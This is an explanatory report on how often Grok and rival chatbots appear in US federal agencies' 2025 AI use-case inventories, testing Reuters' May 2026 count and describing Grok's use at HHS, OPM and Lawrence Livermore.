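# The use of Grok in US federal agencies, as counted by Reuters in May 2026

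## What Reuters reported and who is involved

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI, hardly appears in the US government's records of how federal agencies used AI in 2025. More than 400 of those records name the product an agency used or the company behind it, and three of them name xAI or Grok. The figures come from *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story*, which Reuters published on 21 May 2026, a few weeks before SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, first sold shares to the public. Raphael Satter and Alexandra Alper led the reporting, with Mike Stone and David Jeans.

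Grok's competitors appeared far more often. Reuters counted 234 examples of technology based on OpenAI's models, 33 of products from Google's parent Alphabet, and 26 of Anthropic's model Claude. The OpenAI figure covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, but also Microsoft Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells with its office software and that runs on OpenAI's models. An agency that buys its office software from Microsoft can therefore be counted as using OpenAI's technology without ever having dealt with OpenAI. Copilot makes up a large part of the total. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 102 use cases running on some version of it. The same trade publication found 25 mentions of Claude, one fewer than Reuters.

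Anthropic has since lost the position reflected in Claude's total. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, later described agencies as being in a holding position while Anthropic and the government fought in court.

The 2025 records describe 3,611 individual AI use cases from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive, but only about 400 of them name a vendor. The American Bazaar reported that Grok appeared in three of "more than 400 documented federal AI use cases", as though that were the total. Agencies often left the vendor field blank, and nobody can tell from the records how many of the use cases with no vendor listed involve Grok, Copilot or Claude.

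Reuters places the three references to Grok at two agencies: the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small body that helps states run elections. Elsewhere, the article describes Grok being used for office chores at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, and at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). That makes four agencies and apparently more than three mentions, which is still a very small total.

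### xAI, SpaceX and Musk

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with it. He has run xAI as a competitor for about three years, with Grok as its main product. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) called the results mixed, because Grok's antisemitic answers and sexualized images had overshadowed the company's technical progress.

SpaceX announced on February 2, 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, which Musk also owned, according to *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026). The merged company was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion, according to Scientific American. In a memo on SpaceX's website, Musk argued for putting data centers in orbit because those on the ground could not meet AI's demand for electricity. The merger also meant that federal agencies' use of Grok could matter to SpaceX investors. When SpaceX went public in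 June, at a valuation of $1.77 trillion (Fortune, 2026), investors were paying partly for Grok's prospects.

The AI business was called xAI during the events Reuters described, and it has changed its name twice since the report. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Later that month, the newest name was already attached to a network of consultants and software firms that help businesses adopt Grok (Kovar, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*). SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*), so agencies were trying out an older model in 2025.

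For part of 2025, Musk was also the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration launched early that year to "use modern technology" against waste and fraud in federal programs. DOGE, now defunct, pushed Grok inside the government. According to Reuters, it told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use the chatbot even though the department had not approved it. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, warns that the government's records do not account for AI deployed through DOGE, so the figures may omit such use.

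### What the government counts

The federal Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines an AI use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to carry out an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. A count of use cases is therefore a count of purposes, and gives little indication of how many people use a tool. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs lists a voice bot for its call centers and a tool that summarizes clinical data. Each counts as one use case regardless of how many callers or doctors are involved, as would a trial by three employees.

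An AI use case inventory is the yearly public record of these purposes. A statute, the Advancing American AI Act, and an executive order from December 2020 oblige most federal agencies to publish one. The 2025 edition has two parts:

- The Commercial tools list covers ordinary office software. Agencies tick off which of 20 common uses of off-the-shelf AI they have, such as drafting documents, transcribing meetings or sorting email, and they may name the product. A use that turns up in many offices of one agency needs reporting only once.
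- The Individual entries describe each more specific use case separately. This part holds the 3,611.

Some agencies publish the two separately. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* page, for example, has a spreadsheet for each, and the one for common tools includes estimated numbers of licenses.

Each individual entry also records the project's stage. Both agencies with individual entries for Grok listed it as a pilot, meaning a use case deployed only in a limited test.

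The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, sets the reporting rules and collects the inventories. Its rules exempt the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, the largest single customer for military AI, so the count leaves them out. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole government. In September 2025, the GSA and Musk announced a deal under which xAI offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents each. Agencies had to send their inventories to OMB by 22 December, so they had roughly three months to take up the offer before they filed. Reuters' remark that Grok had been available for eight months is correct as of May 2026, but most of those months came after the filing deadline.

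### Who talked to Reuters and who did not

Reuters based its article on the inventory documents, seven federal employees and three contracting experts. It names none of the employees. Three of its unnamed sources are IT staff at the Department of Agriculture, and one is at the Pentagon and has direct knowledge of how people there use AI. Another person, whom Reuters describes only as familiar with the matter, told Reuters about a bid that xAI lost at Veterans Affairs.

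Reuters also quotes outside experts by name, which makes their remarks easier to assess. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies federal AI adoption at Brookings, called the inventory the "most comprehensive non-military, non-intelligence inventory of AI use cases we have". She also cautioned that agencies differ in what they treat as a use case. Both remarks seem right. Brookings also describes inconsistent reporting in its own study, noting that agencies report on themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include.

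OMB, HHS, the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, did not respond to requests for comment. xAI did not answer detailed questions about Grok's use in government, and most of the other AI companies did not respond. Google declined to comment and pointed to blog posts about its government work.

The agencies that replied gave short answers. An OPM spokesperson said that the AI tool its staff most commonly use is Microsoft Copilot, which fits Reuters' account. The EAC said that its evaluation of Grok was "ongoing". The Department of Agriculture, which is helping xAI through a federal security review, said it was "proud to sponsor Grok" but did not answer a question about how often anyone there used it. Veterans Affairs did not directly address questions about Grok. Nobody Reuters quotes disputed the count, which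 gives it some support, but xAI and OMB would have been best placed to correct it and did not engage.

### The three claims

The article makes three separate claims, and the evidence gets thinner as it goes.

Reuters bases its finding that civilian agencies barely use Grok on documents the agencies wrote themselves and on matching accounts from people inside the government. For example, the three Agriculture employees said they were not aware of anyone using Grok, even though their department was publicly sponsoring it. The documents could be missing some use because of blank vendor fields and the early filing date. But Grok would come near its competitors only if a great deal of its use were missing, and much more than is missing for Copilot.

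Reuters also claims that many people at the Pentagon prefer other companies' tools. This can't be checked against the inventory, because the Department of Defense is exempt from it. xAI does have a $200 million deal with the department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced early in 2026 that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified site for commercial AI models, and in May xAI became one of seven companies to deploy on classified military networks. Reuters bases its claim about staff preferences on one source, who also said that people at DARPA generally did not use Grok and called it "just not the best model out there". He may well be right about DARPA, but one person's view of his colleagues is weak evidence about such a large department, and a research agency full of engineers is probably not typical of it.

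The last claim is that a chatbot the government won't adopt, even at 42 cents, will struggle to win over companies. Vineet Jain, the chief executive of Egnyte, which makes AI-powered software for businesses, called the government's lack of interest a "canary in the coal mine" for SpaceX's ambitions. He took it as a sign that Grok lacks the security that federal work demands, but that is a guess about the agencies' motives. The inventory lists what agencies use, with no place for those that never tried Grok to explain why. They might have worried about security or already had Copilot. Reuters has more direct evidence about companies from Netskope, which monitors how its corporate customers' employees connect to AI services and found very little use of Grok among them. If Netskope's figures are sound, they show weak corporate demand, whatever federal agencies did.

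## How the inventory was compiled and what the count measures

Three federal measures require agencies to publish what AI they use. The first, *Executive Order 13960*, which Trump signed in 2020 near the end of his first term, requires each agency to list its "non-classified and non-sensitive" AI use cases every year, including planned ones. Congress put the duty into law two years later with the Advancing American AI Act, which is reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes*. Under the act, the OMB director must require inventories from agencies for five years, so the statutory duty expires around the start of 2028 unless Congress extends it.

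The third is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from OMB also known by its number, M-25-21. It requires agencies to take an inventory at least once a year, submit it and post a public version.

Both the order and the act exclude AI inside common commercial products, giving word processors as an example, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) still asks agencies about them. In its 2025 guidance, OMB accepted that agencies could not practicably describe every piece of off-the-shelf AI individually, but held that they could not omit all of it and still meet their statutory obligations. As a compromise, it introduced the Commercial tools list that year.

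### The commercial tools list

The list has 20 fixed uses. Six involve reading and writing: drafting documents, polishing written communications, summarizing long reports, using AI tools in word processors, searching agency information, and curating news. Seven are routine office tasks: scheduling meetings, tracking time, transcribing meetings, sorting email, handling help desk tickets, planning routes, and booking travel. The other seven cover image editing, social media posts, charts, computer code, cybersecurity, identifying items in a storage room, and unlocking phones by face recognition.

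For each use it ticks off, an agency names the product and estimates the number of licenses or users as a range. OSHRC, the small federal commission that rules on disputes over workplace safety citations, answered yes to five uses in its completed list. It named "Microsoft 365 apps" for three of them, security software for one and the travel service SAP Concur for one, each with a range of 1 to 100.

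OSHRC's form also has a column of example products, which lists ChatGPT three times, Gemini twice, and Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity once each, but not Grok. If OMB gave other agencies the same examples, which seems likely for a standard form, an official filling it in might have remembered to ask about ChatGPT but not Grok. The effect is probably small, because an office that had adopted Grok would know about it.

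One product can fill much of an agency's list, as it does at the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which investigates trade disputes. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) has eleven rows, and nine of them name M365 Copilot. The commission uses it to transcribe meetings, sort email, write first drafts, improve writing, summarize reports, make charts, write code, search for information and assist with word processing. Every row gives a range of 1 to 100 users. Counting vendor mentions, or rows that name a given company or its product, would give Copilot a total of nine. Yet the commission may have only a few dozen licenses, and the same people probably use them for all nine purposes.

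If a large department gave a chatbot to 10,000 employees who used it only for first drafts, its list would have one row for that chatbot. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the government's major agencies had deployed a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

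A vendor's total on this list depends on how many agencies name its product and for how many kinds of work. The user ranges would roughly show how many people use each product, but Reuters did not report any for Grok.

### The individual entries

The Individual entries take more work. An agency has to explain what problem the AI should solve, what benefits it expects and what the system produces. It also picks one of four stages:

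- Pre-deployment, when the agency is still developing or acquiring the system.
- Pilot, a limited test, which is the stage of all three Grok entries.
- Deployed, when the system is in regular use.
- Retired, when the agency reported the system the year before and has since dropped it.

Many entries therefore describe AI that nobody was using. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file in August 2026, lists 1,479 entries in pre-deployment, 1,040 deployed, 440 pilots and 314 retired. This breakdown omits the remaining 338 of the 3,611 entries.

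Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) put the number of deployed or piloted use cases at 1,818. AI Analytics' figures for those two stages add up to 1,480. The difference matches the 338 entries with no clear stage, so the higher count seems to include them as active, and about 1,500 is a safer estimate.

Agencies use one field to report whether they bought the system, hired a contractor to develop it or built it in-house, with space for the vendor's name. Which fields they must complete depends on the project's stage and risk. Brookings found that most of the 2025 entries give no details about who developed the system. Of the roughly 1,600 that do, about 63%, or around 1,000, involved contractors. Even a completed field may not identify the underlying model, because a contractor that builds a tool on Claude or Grok can be listed under its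 own name.

Neither part of the inventory covers AI at the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, which are exempt. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. They also leave out basic and applied research, except that they must report it if its purpose is to develop an application for their own use, if the AI already has a significant influence on decisions about individuals, or if they have agreed to move it into operations. A physicist at Lawrence Livermore who tries Grok on a research problem, for example, may have nothing to report.

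Agencies can also withhold entries from the public where the law allows, but OMB forbids withholding them just to avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics found 24 entries marked as withheld, 15 of them from NASA. Agencies may have removed others completely.

### Where Reuters' 400 records come from

Reuters' figures rule out reading the 400 or so records that name a vendor as a subset of the 3,611 Individual entries, and the three that name Grok as the pilots at Livermore and the EAC.

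Later in its article, Reuters discusses the Individual entries, which it calls a "second part" of the inventory. It found three references to Grok there, compared with 140 use cases for OpenAI and Microsoft together. Those 140 can't come from the same records as the 234 examples of OpenAI-based technology. The 234 already include Microsoft Copilot, so a combined count for the two companies in the same records would be at least 234.

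The 400 can't be a total for both parts either. If it were, Grok's count would include its three mentions in the Individual entries plus at least one each from OPM and HHS, which the article says use it for office chores. That would make at least five, but Reuters counted three.

This leaves the Commercial tools list. Reuters never names the list, so this is an inference, but other details in the article fit it well. OPM and HHS used Grok for tasks such as drafting documents and posting to social media, both of which are among the 20 fixed uses. Reuters also says the data typically show how many employees use a tool, and the Commercial tools list includes a field for that while Individual entries do not. The total is also about the right size, since there would be 400 records if some 40 agencies each named a product in ten rows.

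On this reading, Grok has six mentions in total, three on the Commercial tools list (at OPM and HHS) and three as pilots among the Individual entries. That is still very few, but the headline comparison of 234 to 3 covers only ordinary office work. For more specialized projects, the figures are 140 and 3. The 140 is also a broad category, because Microsoft sells many AI products unrelated to OpenAI.

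### What the shares mean

Reuters gives the number of records only as "more than 400". Dividing by 400 therefore gives the largest share each company could have.

| Technology named | Records | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-based, including Copilot | 234 | 58.5% |
| Alphabet | 33 | 8.25% |
| Anthropic | 26 | 6.5% |
| xAI | 3 | 0.75% |

If the true total were 450, for example, the OpenAI-based share would fall to 52% and Grok's to 0.67%.

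One row can name several vendors, so the percentages in the table are not market shares and can add up to more or less than 100. OSHRC's cybersecurity row, for example, lists both Microsoft Defender and CrowdStrike Falcon, which makes it one record with two vendor mentions. OpenAI, Alphabet and Anthropic would each have a share of 100% if every row listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The shares in the table add up to 74%, and the remaining 26% cannot be read as the share of other companies.

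The 400 rows also include tasks for which Grok was not a realistic option, such as unlocking phones or booking travel. Grok's share of the rows where a chatbot makes sense, such as drafting memos or writing code, must be higher than its share of all 400.

Comparing Grok directly with other products avoids this problem, though some have their own advantages. Copilot works inside email, meeting and word-processing software, so it fits rows that a separate chatbot usually wouldn't. Alphabet's 33 include products other than Gemini, and OSHRC's form suggests Google Maps for planning routes and the Google Pixel for unlocking phones. Claude, which agencies named almost nine times as often as Grok, is the fairest comparison because both are mainly chatbots and coding tools.

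### Copilot and OpenAI

Reuters grouped Copilot with OpenAI, which helps show whose models federal employees rely on but not which companies win federal customers.

Government Executive counted 102 Copilot use cases, which can be used to roughly test how much the grouping matters. If they come from the same rows as Reuters' 234 mentions, removing them leaves 132 mentions of other OpenAI-based technology, which is still four times Alphabet's total and 44 times Grok's.

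It is not clear whether Reuters and Government Executive counted the same rows. Their totals for Claude, 25 and 26, are so close that they may well have. But Government Executive gives its figures in an article about the 3,611 Individual entries. If it counted those entries, its 102 belong alongside Reuters' 140 and cannot be subtracted from the 234, and the close match on Claude would be a coincidence. Neither article explains its method in enough detail to settle this.

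Anyone counting also has to interpret the agencies' entries. OSHRC entered "Microsoft 365 apps" as the AI it uses to improve written communications. That could mean Copilot or an older writing aid in Word, so two careful people could arrive at different totals for Microsoft.

None of this does much for Grok, which trails Anthropic and Alphabet as well.

### Three months, half of them in a shutdown

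The GSA announced its deal for Grok on September 25, 2025, as part of OneGov, its program of government-wide agreements made directly with technology companies. Agencies' submissions were due at OMB 88 days later, on December 22, and a government shutdown took up 43 of those days. That left agencies 45 days to order Grok, get it through their security reviews and use it for something worth reporting.

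The original schedule was even tighter. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* describes internal guidance from June 2025 that set a November 4 deadline for submissions to OMB, 40 days after the Grok deal. The government was closed for most of those 40 days.

Grok's competitors had only a modest head start under OneGov. The GSA announced its deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August and with Microsoft in early September, three to seven weeks before its deal with xAI. The shutdown delayed all the vendors. The competitors' bigger advantage was that they had federal customers before any of these deals, especially Microsoft, whose office software agencies had used for decades.

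The inventories also kept changing after the December deadline. OMB encouraged agencies to keep their public inventories up to date, and it last updated the consolidated version on April 14, 2026, according to Government Executive. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) first went online on February 10, nearly two weeks after the publication deadline. The agency posted a new version of its Individual entries as late as May 4, but its Commercial tools list still has the February date.

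An agency that adopted Grok in January could therefore have added it to its inventory, but it had little reason to. The April changes that FedScoop describes mostly concerned "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Those systems faced a compliance deadline that month, which did not apply to a chatbot for drafting memos.

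The short window probably explains a good part of the gap between Grok and Copilot. It is a less convincing explanation for the gap between Grok and Claude, because Claude's OneGov deal came only six weeks before Grok's. That comparison is imperfect too, since Anthropic already had government business.

### Missing and inconsistent records

Valerie Wirtschafter, who rated the inventory the best of its kind for civilian agencies, also documented many of its faults. For her Brookings study, she compared three years of inventories and interviewed 11 current and former federal employees at eight agencies. She found that some agencies had listed the statistical programming languages R and Stata as AI use cases, occasionally more than once, while others had not listed them. Some agencies listed the same tool separately for different offices. Two Justice Department offices each listed what appears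 to be the same system for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but disagreed about whether it was high-impact.

Duplicates like these inflate the count most for products that are already widespread. If an agency reports office by office, a tool used in ten offices can generate ten entries instead of one, while a tool used in a single office can still generate only one.

Agencies also omit some AI uses from their inventories. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes a particularly poor case. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late, and its inspector general found that it had omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot in January, after the December deadline, so it may have thought the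 project belonged in the next inventory. The inspector general also told the agency to create a process for collecting AI use cases from all its offices. Without one, a small trial of Grok could easily go unrecorded.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had earlier audited 23 large civilian agencies. It recommended that 15 of them add missing information to their inventories and make the data comply with the rules.

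Errors of this kind make every vendor's count unreliable, but they don't necessarily make Grok's too low compared with the others. If Grok's is too low by comparison, the most likely reason is uncounted use that DOGE promoted, and nobody has published an estimate of how much that might add.

### The published totals

News reports disagree about how many agencies took part and how fast the inventory grew. Government Executive and Global Government Forum give 56 agencies, while Brookings and AI Analytics give 41, though all four describe the same 3,600 or so entries. Most likely, 56 agencies sent something to OMB and 41 of them had Individual entries. The International Trade Commission would be one of the other 15, because it filled in the Commercial tools list and found no other AI to report.

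The growth figures differ because they start from different totals for 2024:

- Brookings calculated growth of 69% from a total of 2,133. That is the figure in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) as of January 23, 2025.
- Government Executive reported growth of 105% from a total of 1,757.

OMB set a deadline of December 16, 2024 for the 2024 inventory and added updates as they came in. The 1,757 is probably an early tally from before the late submissions arrived, so 69% is the better figure for the increase. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) mixes up the two tallies. It reports that the total more than doubled but gives the previous year's total as 2,133, which would put the new total above 4,266.

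Even 69% is a doubtful measure of how much the government's use of AI grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting, with no major change in how it used AI. Without NASA in either year, the growth is 51%. However, the 2025 rules lowered the count by letting agencies move ordinary office tools to the Commercial tools list, which the 3,611 total excludes. The published totals don't show which change had the larger effect.

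Grok's three pilots make up 0.08% of the inventory's 3,611 entries. That percentage doesn't measure Grok's share of federal AI, because many of the entries describe satellite software, fraud detection or medical tools that no chatbot would replace.

### Checking the count

Reuters' figures for the Individual entries should be fairly easy to check, because anyone can search the entries for Grok or xAI. In early 2026, OMB promised a consolidated release "soon" on its GitHub page, *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, and it published the release on April 14.

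The count of 400 records is harder to reproduce if the records come from the Commercial tools list. FedScoop reports that only some agencies shared a separate inventory of commercial products. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department each post their list as a separate file on their own website. Someone repeating the count would have to decide which files to include and how to classify entries like "Microsoft 365 apps".

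The 2026 inventory will be a better test because it will be the first to cover a full year in which agencies could get Grok through the GSA. As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published instructions for it, but agencies may already have them. The 2025 instructions were circulating inside the government by June of that year, and the public learned of them only because FedScoop obtained a copy.

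## The four civilian agencies that listed Grok

Of the four civilian agencies that listed Grok, three (HHS, OPM and Livermore) also gave their whole staff a competing chatbot in 2025.

### Health and Human Services

HHS published two files for 2025, and Grok is only in the Commercial tools list. FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* pointed out that xAI appears there. The main file, which holds the department's 447 Individual entries, doesn't name xAI, so anyone who downloaded only that file would miss HHS's use of Grok.

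On the commercial list, HHS named "xAI gov" as one of the services it used for two purposes. FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure* gives the wording of both:

- "generating first drafts of documents, briefing, or communication materials using AI"
- "scheduling and managing social media posts using AI"

HHS's wording comes from a standard form. Its social media line matches the one in *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), the copy of the form from OSHRC, the workplace safety commission. The wording therefore shows which boxes HHS ticked, but very little about what its staff did with Grok. Grok is an odd fit for that line because the form's example products, ContentStudio and Sprout Social, are tools for planning and scheduling posts. Perhaps someone at HHS used Grok to write the posts and ticked the closest box.

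Neither FedScoop nor Reuters reports how many people at HHS used Grok, but the department's messages to staff suggest that the number was small. In September 2025, the month the GSA announced its Grok deal, Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill sent HHS employees an email with the subject line "AI Deployment", saying that everyone in the department would get ChatGPT, according to 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*. Clark Minor, the department's chief information officer and a former Palantir employee, oversaw the rollout.

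In December, HHS gave all employees access to Claude in addition to ChatGPT. Deputy Secretary O'Neill wrote that they now had "two secure cutting-edge AI capabilities" and suggested that they put a question to both and "compare the responses", according to Alder's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. The two did not include Grok, although HHS reported "xAI gov" to OMB at about the same time, in the inventory that agencies had to file that month.

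The most likely explanation is that only one or a few offices had Grok. Both listed uses are typical of a communications office, and HHS's public nutrition website, RealFood.gov, also linked to the chatbot, though the department left that out of its inventory. This is a guess based only on the two listed uses and the link.

HHS's descriptions of its OpenAI and Microsoft tools are much more specific. Its Office for Civil Rights was piloting ChatGPT to put complex legal concepts into plain language and to look for patterns in court rulings that affect Medicaid. It was also piloting Copilot to speed up correspondence with the public, and gave "staffing shortages" as the reason for both pilots. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was piloting Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches many sources and writes a report. The CDC's entry cites an internal study in which 94% of prompts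 led to successful, high-quality reports, most of them within 30 minutes. The 94% deserves some caution because the CDC was presumably evaluating its own trial, but the agency had at least measured whether the tool worked.

HHS may have used Grok for something similar and failed to record it. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained to FedScoop that HHS had left many fields blank or marked them as sensitive. Still, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings considered the department's inventory one of the more detailed that agencies submitted for 2025, and a large Grok project would be an unlikely omission.

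J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that has joined coalition letters against Grok in government, objected to agencies using the chatbot even for these routine jobs. Grok's record lends the objection some support. FedScoop noted its racist and antisemitic answers, including one in which it used the name "MechaHitler", and the sexualized images of women and children that it produced on X in January 2026. The danger seems greater with social media posts than with first drafts, because several people normally handle a draft before anyone outside the agency reads it. A careful press officer would also read a post before publishing it, but HHS has not explained what checks it had.

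### What HHS did when it lost Claude

In early March 2026, HHS had to find a substitute for Claude, which was a good opportunity for Grok. After Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department's chief information office emailed staff that they could no longer log in to Claude and asked them to move their work to one of the department's "other approved enterprise AI solutions". The office said in the email that ChatGPT and Google Gemini were still available, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*.

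The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, made a similar choice. It had been running Claude inside Elsa, its AI platform for staff, but Gemini would become the main model, according to a notice on an internal website. One FDA employee told NOTUS that there was "no substitute" for Claude in serious scientific work and doubted that Gemini could replace it. That is one anonymous person's opinion, but it suggests that some staff cared a good deal about which model they had.

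The Indian Health Service, another part of HHS, gave blunter instructions in a newsletter that month, *AI Tools for HHS* (2026). Its information security staff named ChatGPT and Gemini as the two chatbots the department had approved for everyday work, linked to each, and told employees not to use AI tools anywhere else, which ruled out Grok.

The newsletter also suggests a possible reason. Both approved chatbots ran in environments with a High authorization, the strictest level granted by FedRAMP, the federal program that reviews the security of cloud services. xAI had only recently begun to seek that authorization when Reuters published its article in May. If HHS wanted High authorization for any chatbot it gave to all its staff, Grok didn't qualify in March. The newsletter does not present this as a rule, though, and a small office might have had permission to use Grok for less sensitive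 work.

HHS has since gone back to Claude. In October 2026 it announced that it intended to give Anthropic a no-bid contract to keep Claude running for its workforce after the company's $1 OneGov deal ended on October 31 (Bruce, 2026, *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*). The department must therefore have restored access sometime after March. It did so while the Pentagon still designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a position that Pentagon official Emil Michael repeated in September (FedScoop, 2026, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*).

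HHS chose to keep Claude even though its nominal price was about to expire, which is probably the clearest evidence of what the department thinks of its chatbots. Accepting a product for $1 or 42 cents is weak evidence of demand, because an agency loses almost nothing if it then ignores the product.

xAI may get another chance at the department. The Anthropic contract comes ahead of a wider competition for AI tools, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). In June, HHS had also asked companies for advice on a short, fixed-price pilot for its "power users", meaning staff who need more than basic chat and summaries, as Nextgov's *HHS issues call for AI to support its 'power users'* (2026) described. Drafting documents, one of the two things HHS listed Grok for, is the kind of basic work that the department was already looking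 beyond.

### The Office of Personnel Management

OPM added Grok to its public inventory on March 4, 2026, in the same update that removed Claude. It listed Grok as "in production", meaning in regular use, a more advanced stage than Livermore or the EAC reported. It dated "first production use" to the first quarter of 2026, and its spokeswoman, McLaurine Pinover, confirmed to FedScoop that this meant the calendar year.

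OPM therefore began using Grok after the year the inventory was meant to cover. Reuters most likely counted this use because OMB kept updating the consolidated records until April. HHS accounts for two of the three uses in Reuters' headline figure, which leaves one for OPM, so the figure would probably have been two without this late addition.

Pinover denied that OPM had added Grok and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, because of Claude's removal, and said that "these initiatives were already underway". Her account is plausible, even though the timing makes it look as though Grok replaced Claude. Anthropic's ban was less than a week old, and few agencies can approve and install a chatbot that quickly. There was also little for Grok to replace, since OPM had Claude only in a sandbox, a controlled environment for testing, and said it was still in the first steps of introducing it.

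A Treasury Department spokesperson told FedScoop that the department's software engineers were using Codex and Gemini, and testing Grok, in place of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Treasury is not one of the agencies in Reuters' count, and the 2025 records would not include its test because it came too late.

OPM's entry is hard to compare with those of other agencies because OPM did not use the standard format. For example, it rated Grok "Low-impact" and some other tools "Medium-impact", terms that the White House's AI rules do not define. Pinover said that the agency planned to change the format and the ratings. The update that added Grok also added Google Maps, Waze and the Apple iPhone, all backdated to earlier quarters. OPM therefore seems to have been tidying up its list in March, and it may have recorded Grok only because someone was checking which products the agency had.

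Under its own AI strategy, OPM adds a use case to its inventory once it reaches the pilot phase. But Grok apparently went from being absent in one version of the inventory to being in production in the next. Either the pilot was very short or OPM did not update the inventory while it was going on. If OPM did not update it, other agencies' pilots could easily be missing too.

OPM has had several AI tools besides Grok. Government Executive's *OPM adds OpenAI to its employees' computers* (2025) reports that the agency's director, Scott Kupor, told employees in September 2025 that they were getting ChatGPT in addition to Microsoft's Copilot chat, which they could already use. OPM's technology office was also building internal chatbots on OpenAI models that it rented through Microsoft's cloud. While OPM had Claude, it was for "summarization, drafting, and decision support". Reuters reports that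 HHS and OPM used Grok for drafting too.

OPM called Copilot its most used AI tool, which is unsurprising because the agency had Copilot before Grok. OPM did not give Reuters a figure, so Grok could have been a close second or had only a handful of users.

When OPM built a chatbot for the public later in 2026, it again chose OpenAI. Federal Workforce Data Chat answers questions about government employment, such as the average salary in each state. It turns each question into a database query, runs it on OPM's records and lets the user see the query. The agency's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that the project took about three months and that the tool runs on GPT-5.6, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). He did not say whether OPM had considered Grok. Having Grok in production for office work evidently did not make it the agency's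 default for new projects, but little more can be read into one technical choice, particularly since OPM had already been building on OpenAI's models for some time.

### Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory

Livermore, a nuclear weapons and science laboratory in California, was the first of the four to start using Grok. Its pilot began at the end of June 2025, almost three months before the GSA announced its deal with xAI. The lab must therefore have obtained Grok some other way, and the 42-cent price can't have attracted it.

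The lab described what it wanted from Grok: "General answers to questions, summarized documentation, document creation, general research." This reads like a trial of a general office assistant, with no mention of physics, weapons, or any problem for which a laboratory would need Grok in particular.

On July 9, less than two weeks after the pilot began, Anthropic announced that Livermore was extending Claude to its entire staff of about 10,000 people. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* called this one of the largest deployments of the company's business product in the Energy Department's laboratories. Anthropic was advertising its own product, and not everyone with access necessarily used it. But Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) also described Claude as available across the lab the following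 February. Grok would have had to be noticeably better than Claude at ordinary tasks to be worth a second lab-wide contract.

Some of the lab's researchers had a third option. Livermore Computing, which runs the lab's supercomputers, offers chat tools based on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. In its slides Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LC AI* (2026), it describes a version for projects that need to search their own documents:

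1. Researchers upload their files, and software extracts the text.
2. The system stores the text in a searchable database.
3. When someone asks a question, the system finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

This overlaps with the "summarized documentation" part of the Grok pilot. It is also attractive to a weapons laboratory because the model runs on the lab's own computers. But according to the slides, availability was limited and each project had a separate setup, so it did not replace a chatbot that everyone could use.

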